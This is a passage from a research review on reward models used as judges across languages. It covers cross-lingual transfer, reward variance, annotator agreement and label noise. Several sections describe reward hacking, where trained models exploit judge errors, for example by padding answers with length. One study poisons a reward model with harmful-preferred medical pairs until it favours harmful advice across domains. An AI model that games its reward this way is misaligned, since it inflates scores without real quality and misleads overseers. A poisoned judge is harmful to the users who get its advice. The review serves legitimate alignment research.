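There is better support for the broader idea that a judge can work in a new language because it computes its scores from a shared representation. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of judge trained from the same language model on the same pairs with the same loss.

An explicit judge is the usual kind, with a scoring layer. An implicit judge has no scoring layer. Its score is

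β log [ P(answer after training) / P(answer before training) ]

where P is the probability that the language model gives to the answer and β is a constant. Every model trained with DPO is also an implicit judge in this sense.

Suppose that training changes only the last layer and leaves the representation fixed. After one training step on a single pair, an explicit judge's score for some new answer changes in proportion to

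h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

where each h is the vector for an answer together with its prompt. Say the training pair is in English and the new answer is a Korean translation of the chosen one. If the product of its vector with the chosen answer's is 0.8, and with the rejected answer's 0.3, its score goes up in proportion to 0.5. The two texts need not share a single word.

For an implicit judge, the change also depends on which tokens the answers share. When a new answer means the same as the chosen one but uses different tokens, its score may go down. In a simplified setting with one-token answers, Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit judge does no better than chance on tokens it hasn't trained on.

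The experiment used six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French or Spanish to change the wording but not the meaning.

| Test | Explicit judge | Implicit judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback answers | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics and code from other datasets | 62.1 | 72.0 |

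Explicit judges did better on the reworded answers, as the theory predicts, but they still lost almost 9 points. The figures pool paraphrases with translations, so they don't show the loss from translation alone. The scoring layer isn't always better, since implicit judges scored 10 points higher than explicit ones when the subject changed (last row).

These results explain why a judge can learn something about Korean answers from English pairs, but they don't show that it learns more from them than from Korean pairs. They also make the collapse measure look stranger, because an explicit judge transfers best when an answer and its translation have similar vectors, which Hong and colleagues count as collapse. Similar vectors should hurt a judge when they make good and bad answers hard to tell apart.

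Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, measured that directly, although in one language and for another purpose. They took published judges and trained them further on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice in which the harmful answer was labeled as preferred. Before this training, one judge, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, never scored the harmful answer higher in 799 test pairs from eight areas of life. After training on the medical pairs, it did so in 87.6 percent of them, including pairs about careers, law and home repairs.

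After the harmful training, the angle between the vectors of sound and harmful answers shrank from 27.6 to 3.5 degrees. It also shrank to about 4 degrees in a control experiment, where both answers in each training pair gave sound medical advice and the label favored the politer one. Yet the control judge still preferred the sound answer over the harmful one in 90.5 percent of pairs. The difference was in a small rotation of the vectors. Sound answers were 1.2 degrees closer than harmful ones to the direction that the scoring layer rewards in the control, whereas harmful answers were 1.1 to 1.4 degrees closer after the harmful training.

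Severe compression can hurt a judge's accuracy, but it doesn't by itself show whether the judge ranks answers correctly. The control judge's error rate rose from zero to 9.5 percent, and its average score gap shrank from 37 to 3, which leaves little room for error. Collapse could plausibly lower the Korean judge's accuracy by a few points, but we can't infer the loss from the geometry, because the labels determine the direction of the remaining difference.

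### Later experiments disagree about English

English does less well in more recent work. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, translated 100,000 graded answers from English into Spanish and Basque and trained judges on each version. These judges write feedback and a grade from 1 to 5 instead of computing a score. The table gives the correlation between their grades and the reference grades, averaged over three 8-billion-parameter models.

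| Trained in | English test | Spanish test | Basque test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.840 | 0.663 | 0.636 |
| Spanish | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.671 |
| Basque | 0.755 | 0.757 | 0.724 |
| All three | 0.793 | 0.785 | 0.766 |
| No training as a judge | 0.602 | 0.468 | 0.567 |

Here the same-language judge beat the English one by 0.108 in Spanish and 0.088 in Basque. Even the Basque judge beat the English judge in Spanish. The training data were translations, as in the earlier study, so translation doesn't always ruin a same-language judge. The setup may have helped, because the grading instructions stayed in English, so the Spanish and Basque judges were trained on two languages at once. Professional translators also corrected the test. But the test has only 500 items, and GPT-4o wrote its answers to match each grade, so once again it doesn't include any native speaker's preferences.

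The same paper compares the effect of the training data's language with that of the base model's language skills. Latxa, a version of Llama adapted to Basque, scored 0.760 on the Basque test after training as a judge on English data, while an ordinary Llama model trained on Basque data scored 0.717. For a company that has to choose, this suggests looking for a base model that knows the language well before paying to translate the preference pairs.

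Zubiaga and colleagues also found something close to the damage predicted by the collapse explanation. On a second test, training a 70-billion-parameter model as a judge lowered its correlation with human grades from 0.424 to 0.336 in Basque and from 0.594 to 0.440 in English. The 8-billion-parameter version improved on the same test. Judge training can therefore remove some of a strong model's existing ability. However, the loss was larger in English than in Basque, and the researchers attribute it to the model giving top grades more often after training.

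Whether translated training data help seems to depend on whether the test is translated. In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) added to English judge data either translations into three languages or the same amount of new material that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote directly in those languages. They tested the resulting judges on M-RewardBench, which is translated, and on MM-Eval, which consists mostly of items by native speakers.

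| Training data | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 78.2 | 64.6 |
| English plus translations | 78.2 | 62.8 |
| English plus text written in each language | 76.9 | 64.8 |

Translations did better on the translated test and worse on the other. The differences are small, but they suggest that the earlier study might have ranked the judges differently on a test written by Korean or Chinese speakers. Such tests are still unusual. Newer benchmarks follow *M-RewardBench* in translating an English test. *Lost in Translation* (2026), for example, translates one into 25 languages to evaluate judges of images and text.

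Accuracy also understated the value of the extra languages. Pombal and colleagues had each judge pick the best of 30 answers in French, Chinese and Hindi. The chosen answers beat the model's ordinary ones 61.4 percent of the time with the English-only judge, 66.5 percent with translations added and 68.7 percent with text written in each language. Although another AI model made these comparisons, they are evidence against the idea that English data are enough.

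*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) finds that English is often not the best language to transfer from, though it studies reinforcement learning of the answering models rather than of judges. For two Qwen models, training in Bengali gave the best transfer to Chinese.

### Languages the base model hardly knows

Transfer through a shared representation requires that the base model has learned the language being tested. Most of the evidence for the English advantage comes from languages with plenty of text online. In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested a published 8-billion-parameter judge on Bodo, a language of northeastern India. They gave it a safe and an unsafe answer to a request for instructions on hotwiring cars. The judge scored the safe answer higher in English and Hindi, but in Bodo it scored the unsafe answer higher (−2.45 versus −3.64). Over many such pairs, the scores of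 safe and unsafe Bodo answers largely overlapped.

A judge can recover some of the missing ability without further training. Ghosal and colleagues trained a search tool to find helpful examples of good and bad answers in related, better-documented languages such as Hindi, and placed them before the text to be judged. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge, this raised accuracy in Bodo by 12.8 percent. Native preference pairs might raise accuracy further, but they are expensive to collect in languages like Bodo, so an outside judge may win simply because no native judge exists.

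Other languages fall across a wide range between Spanish and Bodo. Gureja and colleagues found that scoring judges did more than 8 percent worse on average in 23 other languages than they did in English, while judges that write out a verdict did about 3 percent worse. The best of the scoring judges was right 79.8 percent of the time in Spanish and 64.0 percent in Hebrew. These models date from 2024, and *CroCo* (2026) reports that a newer Skywork judge outperforms the original baselines on the same benchmark.

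Language can also shift a judge's scores without changing its ranking of two answers in the same language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) uses parallel texts and finds a bias in favor of languages with less training text. Pairwise accuracy can't detect such a bias when both answers are in Korean. The bias would matter if the judge had to choose between an English answer and a Korean answer from the cooking assistant.

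A judge could score perfectly on translated pairs and still miss much of what makes an answer good for a local reader. For example, an American recipe translated into flawless Korean may call for an ingredient that isn't sold in Seoul. *MENLO* (2025) covers 47 languages and evaluates whether a response is fluent, has the right tone, suits the place and gets local facts right. It also uses one of its judges to train a model, but leaves out the questions about local facts because the judges were still not good enough at them.

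## What happens when the judge is used to improve a model

Wu and colleagues compared judges trained on local ratings instead of translated preferences. Native or advanced speakers then evaluated the outputs of models steered with these judges.

For summarization, the ratings came from Seahorse, a dataset of summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. Each judge was trained on individual summaries that raters had marked as good or bad, about 14,000 in English and about 8,000 in each of the other languages. For dialogue, the data were preference pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of human-rated chats, with about 22,000 pairs in English, 13,700 in Spanish and 2,600 in Russian. Within each task, all the judges and the models they were used to improve started from the same multilingual pretrained model.

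Each summarization judge was used to improve a model in all six languages, once by best-of-n with 64 drafts and once by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did not work well for dialogue, so the main dialogue results use best-of-n.

### What people preferred

People evaluated only the English and Spanish outputs. The table lists every case where a foreign judge had a higher win rate than the native one. The ranges are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from 250 comparisons per judge for reinforcement learning and 100 for best-of-n.

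| Outputs and method | Native judge | Foreign judges that did better |
|---|---|---|
| English summaries, reinforcement learning | 61.4 (55–67) | Vietnamese 66.2 (60–72), German 64.4 (58–70), Turkish 63.3 (57–69), Russian 61.9 (56–68) |
| Spanish summaries, reinforcement learning | 62.7 (57–69) | English 65.9 (60–72), Turkish 64.9 (59–71), Vietnamese 64.7 (59–71), German 64.2 (58–70) |
| English summaries, best-of-n | 60.9 (51–70) | Spanish 62.6 (53–72), Turkish 61.8 (52–71), German 61.0 (51–71) |
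| Spanish summaries, best-of-n | 69.0 (60–78) | none |
| English dialogue, best-of-n | 67.6 (58–77) | Spanish 71.4 (63–80) |
| Spanish dialogue, best-of-n | 56.4 (47–66) | none |

None of these wins is clear on its own. The largest lead is 4.8 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 4.3 points if the two samples are independent. Foreign judges did better in eight of the ten reinforcement learning comparisons, but that is weaker evidence than it looks because all ten depend on only two native results. If the English judge's result was low by chance in its 250 comparisons, all five foreign judges measured against it look better. On average, the foreign judges led by about 1.5 points in reinforcement learning and trailed by 3 to 4.5 points in best-of-n summarization.

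The human results are much better evidence that judges trained on outside data work at all. With reinforcement learning, every model trained using one of these judges wrote summaries that people preferred to the unsteered model's by more than chance would explain.

### One judge that won everywhere

Two language models, PaLM-2-L and GPT-4, evaluated far more outputs than people could. In best-of-n summarization, foreign judges beat native ones in 17 of 30 comparisons according to PaLM-2-L and in 16 according to GPT-4. Five of PaLM-2-L's 17 were wins for the English judge, which beat the native judge in every other language. The next table compares the English and native judges on their accuracy at predicting local raters' labels and on the win rate of the summaries they selected.

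| Target language | Accuracy, native judge | Accuracy, English judge | Win rate, native judge | Win rate, English judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.0 | 62.2 | 52.3 | 56.4 |
| Spanish | 72.3 | 67.9 | 62.4 | 66.1 |
| Russian | 65.7 | 66.3 | 63.6 | 70.7 |
| Turkish | 73.2 | 66.5 | 60.4 | 67.2 |
| Vietnamese | 71.3 | 70.8 | 58.0 | 63.1 |

The English judge was also the best one for English summaries, which suggests that its advantage didn't come from being trained on a different language than the target's. A simpler explanation is that it was a better judge, perhaps because it had nearly twice as many ratings to learn from. Wu and colleagues suggest that there may also have been more English annotators, and that they may have been more careful.

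Dialogue shows the effect of data volume more clearly. The Russian judge, trained on only 2,600 pairs, predicted 64.4 percent of Russian preferences, while the English judge predicted 76.3 percent and the Spanish judge 77.0 percent. A simple rule based on length predicted 71.1 percent. The test has only 135 pairs, but PaLM-2-L also rated the Russian judge's selections lowest.

The model evaluators' results for particular judges should be treated with some caution, though. For dialogue, both evaluators favored the English judge in English and Spanish, whereas people favored the Spanish judge in both languages. The human samples are too small to show which result is right.

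### Is a foreign judge harder to exploit?

Overoptimization happens when a model keeps raising its score by exploiting a judge's errors while the quality of its outputs stalls or falls. For example, if a Spanish judge has learned to reward the word "según" ("according to"), a Spanish model can raise its score just by writing that word more often. Wu and colleagues suspect that foreign judges are harder to exploit because a model seldom writes the foreign words they overrate.

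Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study a simplified language model in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They prove that if a judge errs only on outputs the model is very unlikely to write, training with that judge gives nearly the same model as training with the true scores, at least for a limited time. But an English judge also makes mistakes about ordinary Spanish, possibly more than a Spanish judge does, and the proof doesn't show that those mistakes are harmless.

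There is little direct evidence. Foreign judges won much less often when the native judge scored the outputs. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that the native judge overrates outputs that exploit it. But in best-of-n, this would happen even without exploitation. The native judge picks the draft it scores highest, so it can't give a higher score to another judge's pick from the same drafts.

They also tried to predict the judges' scores from the words in each text, ignoring word order. On average, the predictions explained 65% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.65) when judge and text shared a language and 63% when they didn't. Since word counts predict a foreign judge's scores almost as well as a native one's, a model can probably exploit both kinds of judge.

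For their remaining evidence, Wu and colleagues compare using a foreign judge directly with first translating its training data into the target language. Both judges learn from the same ratings, but only the one trained on translated data can pick up quirks about words in the target language. Direct use had an average win rate of 58.8 percent over 30 language pairs, against 57.5 percent for translation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that translation errors could explain the difference. About three quarters of it comes from the English ratings alone. With the Russian ratings, translation did better, at 56.0 percent against 53.8 percent.

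The hypothesis also has to explain why Wu and colleagues saw no clear sign of overoptimization. They found no clear relationship between win rates and KL divergence, which measures how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. Most of the models hadn't moved far. In reinforcement learning, the divergence was between 0.45 and 2.5 for English summaries and never above 0.15 for Russian ones, so the Russian models had little opportunity to exploit any judge. For best-of-n with 64 drafts, the divergence is at most log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2.

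Some of the easiest errors to exploit also don't depend on vocabulary. The dialogue judges agreed with the length rule on 73 percent of pairs, while their accuracy alone would predict about 57 percent. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that a model trained with a 7-billion-parameter judge raised its score mainly by writing longer answers, whereas answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter judge. A Spanish model can write longer answers as easily as an English one, so changing the judge's language won't by itself remove this weakness.

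### Does accuracy predict usefulness?

Wu and colleagues ranked the summarization judges for each target language once by accuracy and once by the win rate of the models they were used to improve. The average Kendall rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.1, so the more accurate of two judges also led to the higher win rate only about 55 percent of the time.

Part of the reason may be how accuracy was measured. Raters had marked each summary as good or bad, so a judge's accuracy depended on matching the local raters' cutoff between the two. An English judge could rank German summaries correctly but use the wrong cutoff, which would lower its accuracy without affecting which of 64 drafts it selects.

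Accuracy predicted results better in an experiment with human voters. For *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and had nine published judges score them. For each judge, they paired its top-scoring answer to each prompt with one of the others and trained a copy of Llama on those pairs with DPO. They put the trained models on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes from visitors, who didn't know which model had written which answer. They ran the experiment to validate Preference Proxy Evaluations, the benchmark that supplied the Chatbot Arena test in the forum experiments.

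A judge's accuracy on earlier Chatbot Arena votes was the best predictor of how well the model trained with it performed, with a correlation of about 0.77. Accuracy in the judge's weaker categories predicted performance slightly better, perhaps because training exploits the judge's weaknesses. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results. The earlier votes came from the same website as the final votes, so these results suggest testing a judge on the target's own labels, wherever its training data came from.

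With nine judges, however, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. One exception to the pattern was a judge called OffsetBias. In the figures LMArena published for difficult prompts, it predicted 59.1 percent of votes, slightly less than a baseline that judges answers by length, yet its model finished fourth of the nine. Four judges, including the largest, which has 340 billion parameters, produced models that scored no higher than the original Llama. Even the best judge's model would beat the original in only about 55 percent of votes.

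Frick and colleagues also point out that their training method had less risk of overoptimization. The judges labeled a fixed set of answers once, so the model could not try new answers to find ones the judges would score highly. Reinforcement learning allows this, and a judge's accuracy may predict the results less well there.

### How a less accurate judge can teach better

Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores, but reinforcement learning depends on it. Suppose the cooking assistant is equally likely to write three drafts, whose true quality is 0, 0.5 and 1. Judge A scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, which is the right order. Judge B scores them 0.2, 0 and 1, so it gets one of the three pairs wrong. Reinforcement learning makes a draft more likely in proportion to how far its score is above average. In a simple model of this process, true quality at first rises 40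 times as fast with judge B as with judge A.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the missing property reward variance, the variance V of a judge's scores over the answers that the model is likely to write. They prove that

time to reach a given improvement ≥ constant × V^(−1/3)

If the variance falls to a thousandth of its value, the minimum training time rises tenfold, no matter how accurate the judge is. The variance depends on the model as well as the judge, so the same judge can be effective for training one model but not another.

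To test the theory, they used ArmoRM in place of people to label the training pairs and measure the final quality. They trained five judges on different mixtures of answers from the model they wanted to improve and answers from UltraFeedback. They also built a judge that ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did but compressed the scores. They adjusted all the judges to a common scale so that larger numbers would not give any judge an advantage.

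| Source of the judge's training answers | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Half from each | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| None (ArmoRM's ranking, squeezed scores) | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

After one pass through the prompts, the improvement in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The perfectly accurate judge improved the model more slowly than less accurate ones. For a while, some of the trained judges improved the model faster than ArmoRM, which defined true quality.

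The experiment supports using native data for the prompts and outputs. On the UltraFeedback test, the judge trained on outside answers scored 76.2 percent and the one trained on the model's own answers scored 63.0 percent, so a developer choosing by that test would take the first. But Razin and colleagues found that judges accurate on UltraFeedback but inaccurate on the model's own answers worked poorly for training the model and tended to cause overoptimization.

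Accuracy matters more as training continues, because the model has more time to exploit the judge's errors. In best-of-n it matters from the start, since only the order of the scores counts and no judge can do better than a perfectly accurate one. Reward variance might therefore explain some of the foreign wins in Wu and colleagues' reinforcement learning, but not those in best-of-n. The Vietnamese judge did move the English summarization model almost twice as far from its starting point as the native judge, but the German judge moved it less than the native judge and still had a higher win rate.

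A judge's errors can also speed up learning. Say the assistant writes a poor answer 50 percent of the time, a mediocre one 45 percent and an excellent one 5 percent, with true scores of 0, 0.6 and 1. The average score is 0.32. The push that training gives each answer is its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average, which is 0.126 for the mediocre answer and 0.034 for the excellent one. Training on the true scores therefore favors the mediocre answer at first. If the judge wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to 0.05 and only the excellent answer gets a positive push.

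Shang and colleagues prove that training on the true scores can get stuck near mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time, and that an error like this one can prevent it. They also developed accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful errors. These usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

### When outside judges teach badly

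Larger tests with published and newly trained judges give little support to the idea that a foreign judge resists exploitation. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used 113 judges to select the best of 16 answers, and the judges' benchmark accuracy correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. They then used 17 judges for reinforcement learning. Above a fairly modest level of accuracy, more accurate judges no longer produced better models, but where the judge came from mattered a great deal.

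Results dropped significantly when the judge was built on a different model from the one being trained, even if both were from the Llama family. They also dropped when the judge had learned from different prompts than those used to train the model. Some of the highest-scoring judges on the benchmark hardly helped. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the recipe of a good judge instead of using the judge itself. Their results need not contradict those of Wu and colleagues, whose judges were trained on other languages but shared a pretrained model with the models they were used to train. Using a judge from another language may be safer than using one built on another model.

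*R-Align* (2026) describes an extreme case in which two judges with similar benchmark accuracy were used to train the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model's score rose during training with both judges, but its results on separate tests of general ability, science, code and following instructions kept improving with one judge and collapsed with the other. The successful judge was itself a Qwen3 model, which fits the finding about shared origins, but two judges are too few to test that finding.

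More accurate judges can also be exploited sooner. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges of creative writing that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but they produced worse writers in seven of eight matched settings. In one setting, the writer trained with a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803, then fell to 501. A writer trained with the same judge model before that model had learned any story preferences ended at 542.

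The ratings came from a large AI judge that also answered immediately, and it may have made some of the same errors as the smaller judges of that type. A limited follow-up with a different AI judge was inconclusive. Raychev and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that a more accurate judge is not always more useful, but weaker evidence about which type of judge people would prefer.

### Asking native speakers

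Newer experiments with native speakers cover only parts of Wu and colleagues' comparison. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) trained a Norwegian model by reinforcement learning with a judge that doesn't write fluent Norwegian. Five native speakers preferred this model's language to that of a model trained on translated answers in 67.5 percent of comparisons.

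The judge could not have taught the model fluent Norwegian. The model learned it in pretraining and kept it because later training used only the model's own answers. The judge scored general quality with the help of an English reference answer, while the native speakers compared only fluency. The result shows that a foreign judge need not harm a model's fluency, but the experiment had no native judge for comparison. The judge was also a general language model following written instructions, not one trained on preference pairs.

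*MENLO* trains a 4-billion-parameter model with a native judge, which was itself trained on human ratings. In ten of the paper's 47 language varieties, native speakers preferred the trained model's answers in 55.7 percent of comparisons and the original model's in 35.2 percent. For the same ten varieties, an AI evaluator preferred the trained model's answers in 69.7 percent of comparisons and the original's in 9.6 percent, and its estimate of the improvement in average score was more than twice the native speakers'. A judge trained only on the English ratings was less accurate than the baseline across the 47 varieties, but the researchers did not use it to train a model.

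The AI evaluator's exaggeration is a reason to be cautious about gains from outside data that only AI evaluators have measured, including the better chatbots that Hong and colleagues obtained with English judges. The same caution applies to *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025), which found that a judge derived from an English-trained model was more accurate on average across five languages than one trained on real multilingual votes from Chatbot Arena. The paper measured accuracy against GPT-4o's answers, on 100 pairs per language built with the English-derived judge itself.

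## What studies of annotators show about the labels

Those experiments used native speakers as the standard for judging the AI evaluators, just as nearly every test of a judge uses annotators' choices. A native judge is also trained on such choices. The meaning of its win or loss therefore depends on how well the labels reflect what the annotators, or the users they represent, want.

### How often annotators agree

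The best-known agreement rates come from three early projects. Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement for summaries of forum posts, OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* measured it for customer prompts, and Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) measured it for open-ended dialogue. Newer papers report figures for very different tasks. Annotators for *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) chose the more persuasive of two arguments, and those for *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) decided whether a chatbot's answer broke a written rule. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their own choices after three days.

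| Task | Year | Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of forum posts | 2020 | two labelers | 72% |
| Summaries of forum posts | 2020 | two researchers | 73% |
| Customer prompts | 2022 | two labelers who supplied training data | 73% |
| Customer prompts | 2022 | two labelers who did not | 77% |
| Open-ended dialogue | 2022 | a researcher and a crowdworker | about 63% |
| More persuasive argument | 2026 | two annotators | 56% |
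| Answers to one's own questions | 2026 | the same person, three days apart | 68% |
| Violations of a written rule | 2026 | two annotators | 89% |

The 63 percent is the rate at which Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers, not with one another.

Agreement depends heavily on how much guidance annotators get. Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant. Stiennon and colleagues wrote detailed instructions, gave labelers feedback during a paid training period and dismissed the lowest performers. Annotators given a written rule to apply agreed almost 90 percent of the time. But such agreement mostly shows that annotators follow the same guidelines, which may not match what users want.

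People in the memory study compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair was written with access to personal information about them and the other without it. These people were about as close to the target as annotators can be, but when they judged pairs a second time, they picked the same answer in only 51 of 75 cases. They repeated 74 percent of their strong preferences and 59 percent of their slight ones. If random mistakes caused all the changes, each label had about a one in five chance of being wrong.

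That estimate is rough because it comes from only ten people, and some of them may have switched to "about the same" the second time without reversing their choice. But the researchers chose pairs whose answers differed substantially, so people may be even less consistent on ordinary pairs.

### What random errors do to a test

Suppose a judge picks the truly preferred answer with probability a, and each test label has the same chance r of being wrong. The judge matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

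measured accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r = a(1 − 2r) + r

If 25 percent of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect judge would score only 75 percent. A judge with a true accuracy of 92 percent would score 71 percent, and one with a true accuracy of 85 percent would score 67.5, so the gap between them would shrink from 7 points to 3.5.

We can also use the formula to calculate a judge's true lead from its measured lead. The image judge MPS beat the native judge on ImageReward's test set by 2.4 points. If a quarter of those test labels were random errors, its true lead would be 4.8 points.

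Random label errors don't change which judge is ahead on average, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, but they can change which one wins a small test. Suppose the judges with true accuracies of 92 and 85 percent make independent mistakes and are tested on 500 pairs. The worse judge would come out ahead in about one in 4,000 such tests with clean labels, and in about one in 24 with a quarter of the labels flipped. Some of the narrow wins for outside data in the literature probably arose this way, especially since researchers are more likely to remark on surprising results.

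### Errors that follow a pattern

Annotators also make mistakes that don't average out. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, had crowdworkers mark the errors, and checked a subset more carefully themselves. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in answers that sounded confident. They also marked more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers in the models' ordinary tone, while the researchers found fewer, perhaps because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

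A separate group of annotators rated the overall quality of the answers, and these ratings rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). Better answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation alone doesn't prove a bias. But in another of the paper's experiments, factual errors lowered the overall rating much less than refusals to answer.

Anthropic's researchers saw something similar. They had told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, yet the crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, which anyone can discover with one click. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the judge trained on such choices was confidently wrong in three cases. Each time it preferred a polished but misleading answer to one that admitted not knowing. (The researchers suggest that this may partly be because people had written the misleading answers, whereas the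 judge had trained only on answers from models.)

When the same annotators supply the training and test labels, their systematic errors favor the native judge. Suppose the cooking assistant's users pick a confident but wrong recipe on 10 percent of pairs, and both judges are right on 80 percent of the rest. The native judge has learned to reward confidence, so it matches all the mistaken labels and scores 82 percent. The foreign judge prefers the correct recipe on those pairs, so it matches none of the mistaken labels and scores 72 percent. Measured against what the users would choose on reflection, the scores are reversed, with the foreign judge at 82 percent and the native judge at 72.

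This penalty disappears if the foreign judge's annotators had the same weakness. People in many places probably trust a confident tone more than they should, so a foreign judge may predict the target's labels well partly because it has learned the same mistake. Its accuracy score would still be correct, but the accuracy that comes from the shared mistake would not benefit users.

### Mistakes and differences in taste

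Agreement rates can't show whether annotators made mistakes or wanted different things. If everyone prefers the same answer but a quarter of all labels are random errors, two annotators agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 percent, of pairs. They also agree 62.5 percent of the time if nobody makes mistakes but, on every pair, 75 percent of people prefer one answer and 25 percent the other. The best possible judge matches 75 percent of the labels in both cases, but it gives everyone what they want in the first case and overrides a quarter of the population on every pair in the second.

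When people split 60 to 40 between two answers, the best single judge agrees with 60 percent of the votes. Its pairwise accuracy is the same whether different people are in the minority each time, so that everyone gets the answer they prefer 60 percent of the time, or the same people are always in the minority and never get the answer they prefer.

Asking people the same question twice helps to separate mistakes from taste, because people with firm tastes repeat their choices while people who click at random contradict themselves. The memory study suggests that much ordinary disagreement is inconsistency. But someone who always trusts the more confident answer will make the same mistake both times, and it will be misread as taste.

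Discussion can catch some of these mistakes. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, pairs of researchers agreed on about 65 percent of the hardest comparisons and 80 percent of the easiest, but on about 95 percent of those they had discussed. At least some of the original disagreements must have been oversights, although people also defer to their colleagues. Removing the labelers who agreed least with others did not improve the judge, although one might have expected it to if those labelers had only been careless.

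In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to sort disagreements by cause, using two datasets in which several people had labeled each pair of answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39 percent of all pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. Three of the researchers read 50 disagreements from each dataset and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

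| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in one of the answers | 14% | 24% |

The evidence doesn't fully support the researchers' conclusion that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. A misplaced click leaves no trace in the text, and almost any two chatbot answers differ in length or formatting, so a reader can mistake the error for a difference in taste. Excluding pairs with only slight preferences also removed many of the cases in which people are least consistent. Still, differences in style and ambiguous prompts are clearly common, and training annotators better wouldn't eliminate them.

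Judges trained in the usual way score two answers almost as far apart when annotators strongly disagree about them as when they agree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a judge on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, which run from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points where annotators agreed, and by 1.34 where some strongly preferred one answer and some strongly preferred the other. A judge that predicted a range of scores for each answer was better at telling divided pairs from unanimous ones.

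Maarten Sap and colleagues (2022) found that judgments of offensive language can vary with a rater's background and identity. DICES, a 2023 dataset on chatbot safety, records the demographics of several raters for each conversation so that researchers can study such differences.

A judge trained elsewhere can be consistently wrong about the target's tastes. In the memory study, people preferred the answer with ordinary personalization, which used their personal information, in 38.7 percent of comparisons and the answer without it in 41.9 percent. Published judges chose the personalized answer much more often than the users did. On pairs where users had a strong preference, published Skywork judges picked the answer the user preferred 58.8 percent of the time on average.

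A simple native judge, trained on fewer than 300 of these choices, correctly predicted 72.8 percent of the choices made by people who were not in its training data. It weighed 12 features that an AI model had scored or measured, such as whether an answer made unwarranted assumptions about the user. A few hundred native labels can therefore be more useful than a very large foreign dataset when the foreign annotators never had to consider the question that matters to the target's users.

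### Do countries want different answers?

How well one country's labels can replace another's depends on how much the two countries' preferences differ. Two datasets address this directly, PRISM and Community Alignment (the "Community" data in which judges memorized recruitment patterns).

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports ratings from 1,500 English speakers recruited in late 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The researchers sought samples of 300 people each in the United States and Britain that matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller national studies to balance the other world regions. The participants, who were born in 75 countries, talked with 21 chatbots about anything they liked, something related to their values, or a controversial issue. They rated up to four answers to each opening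 message on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect".

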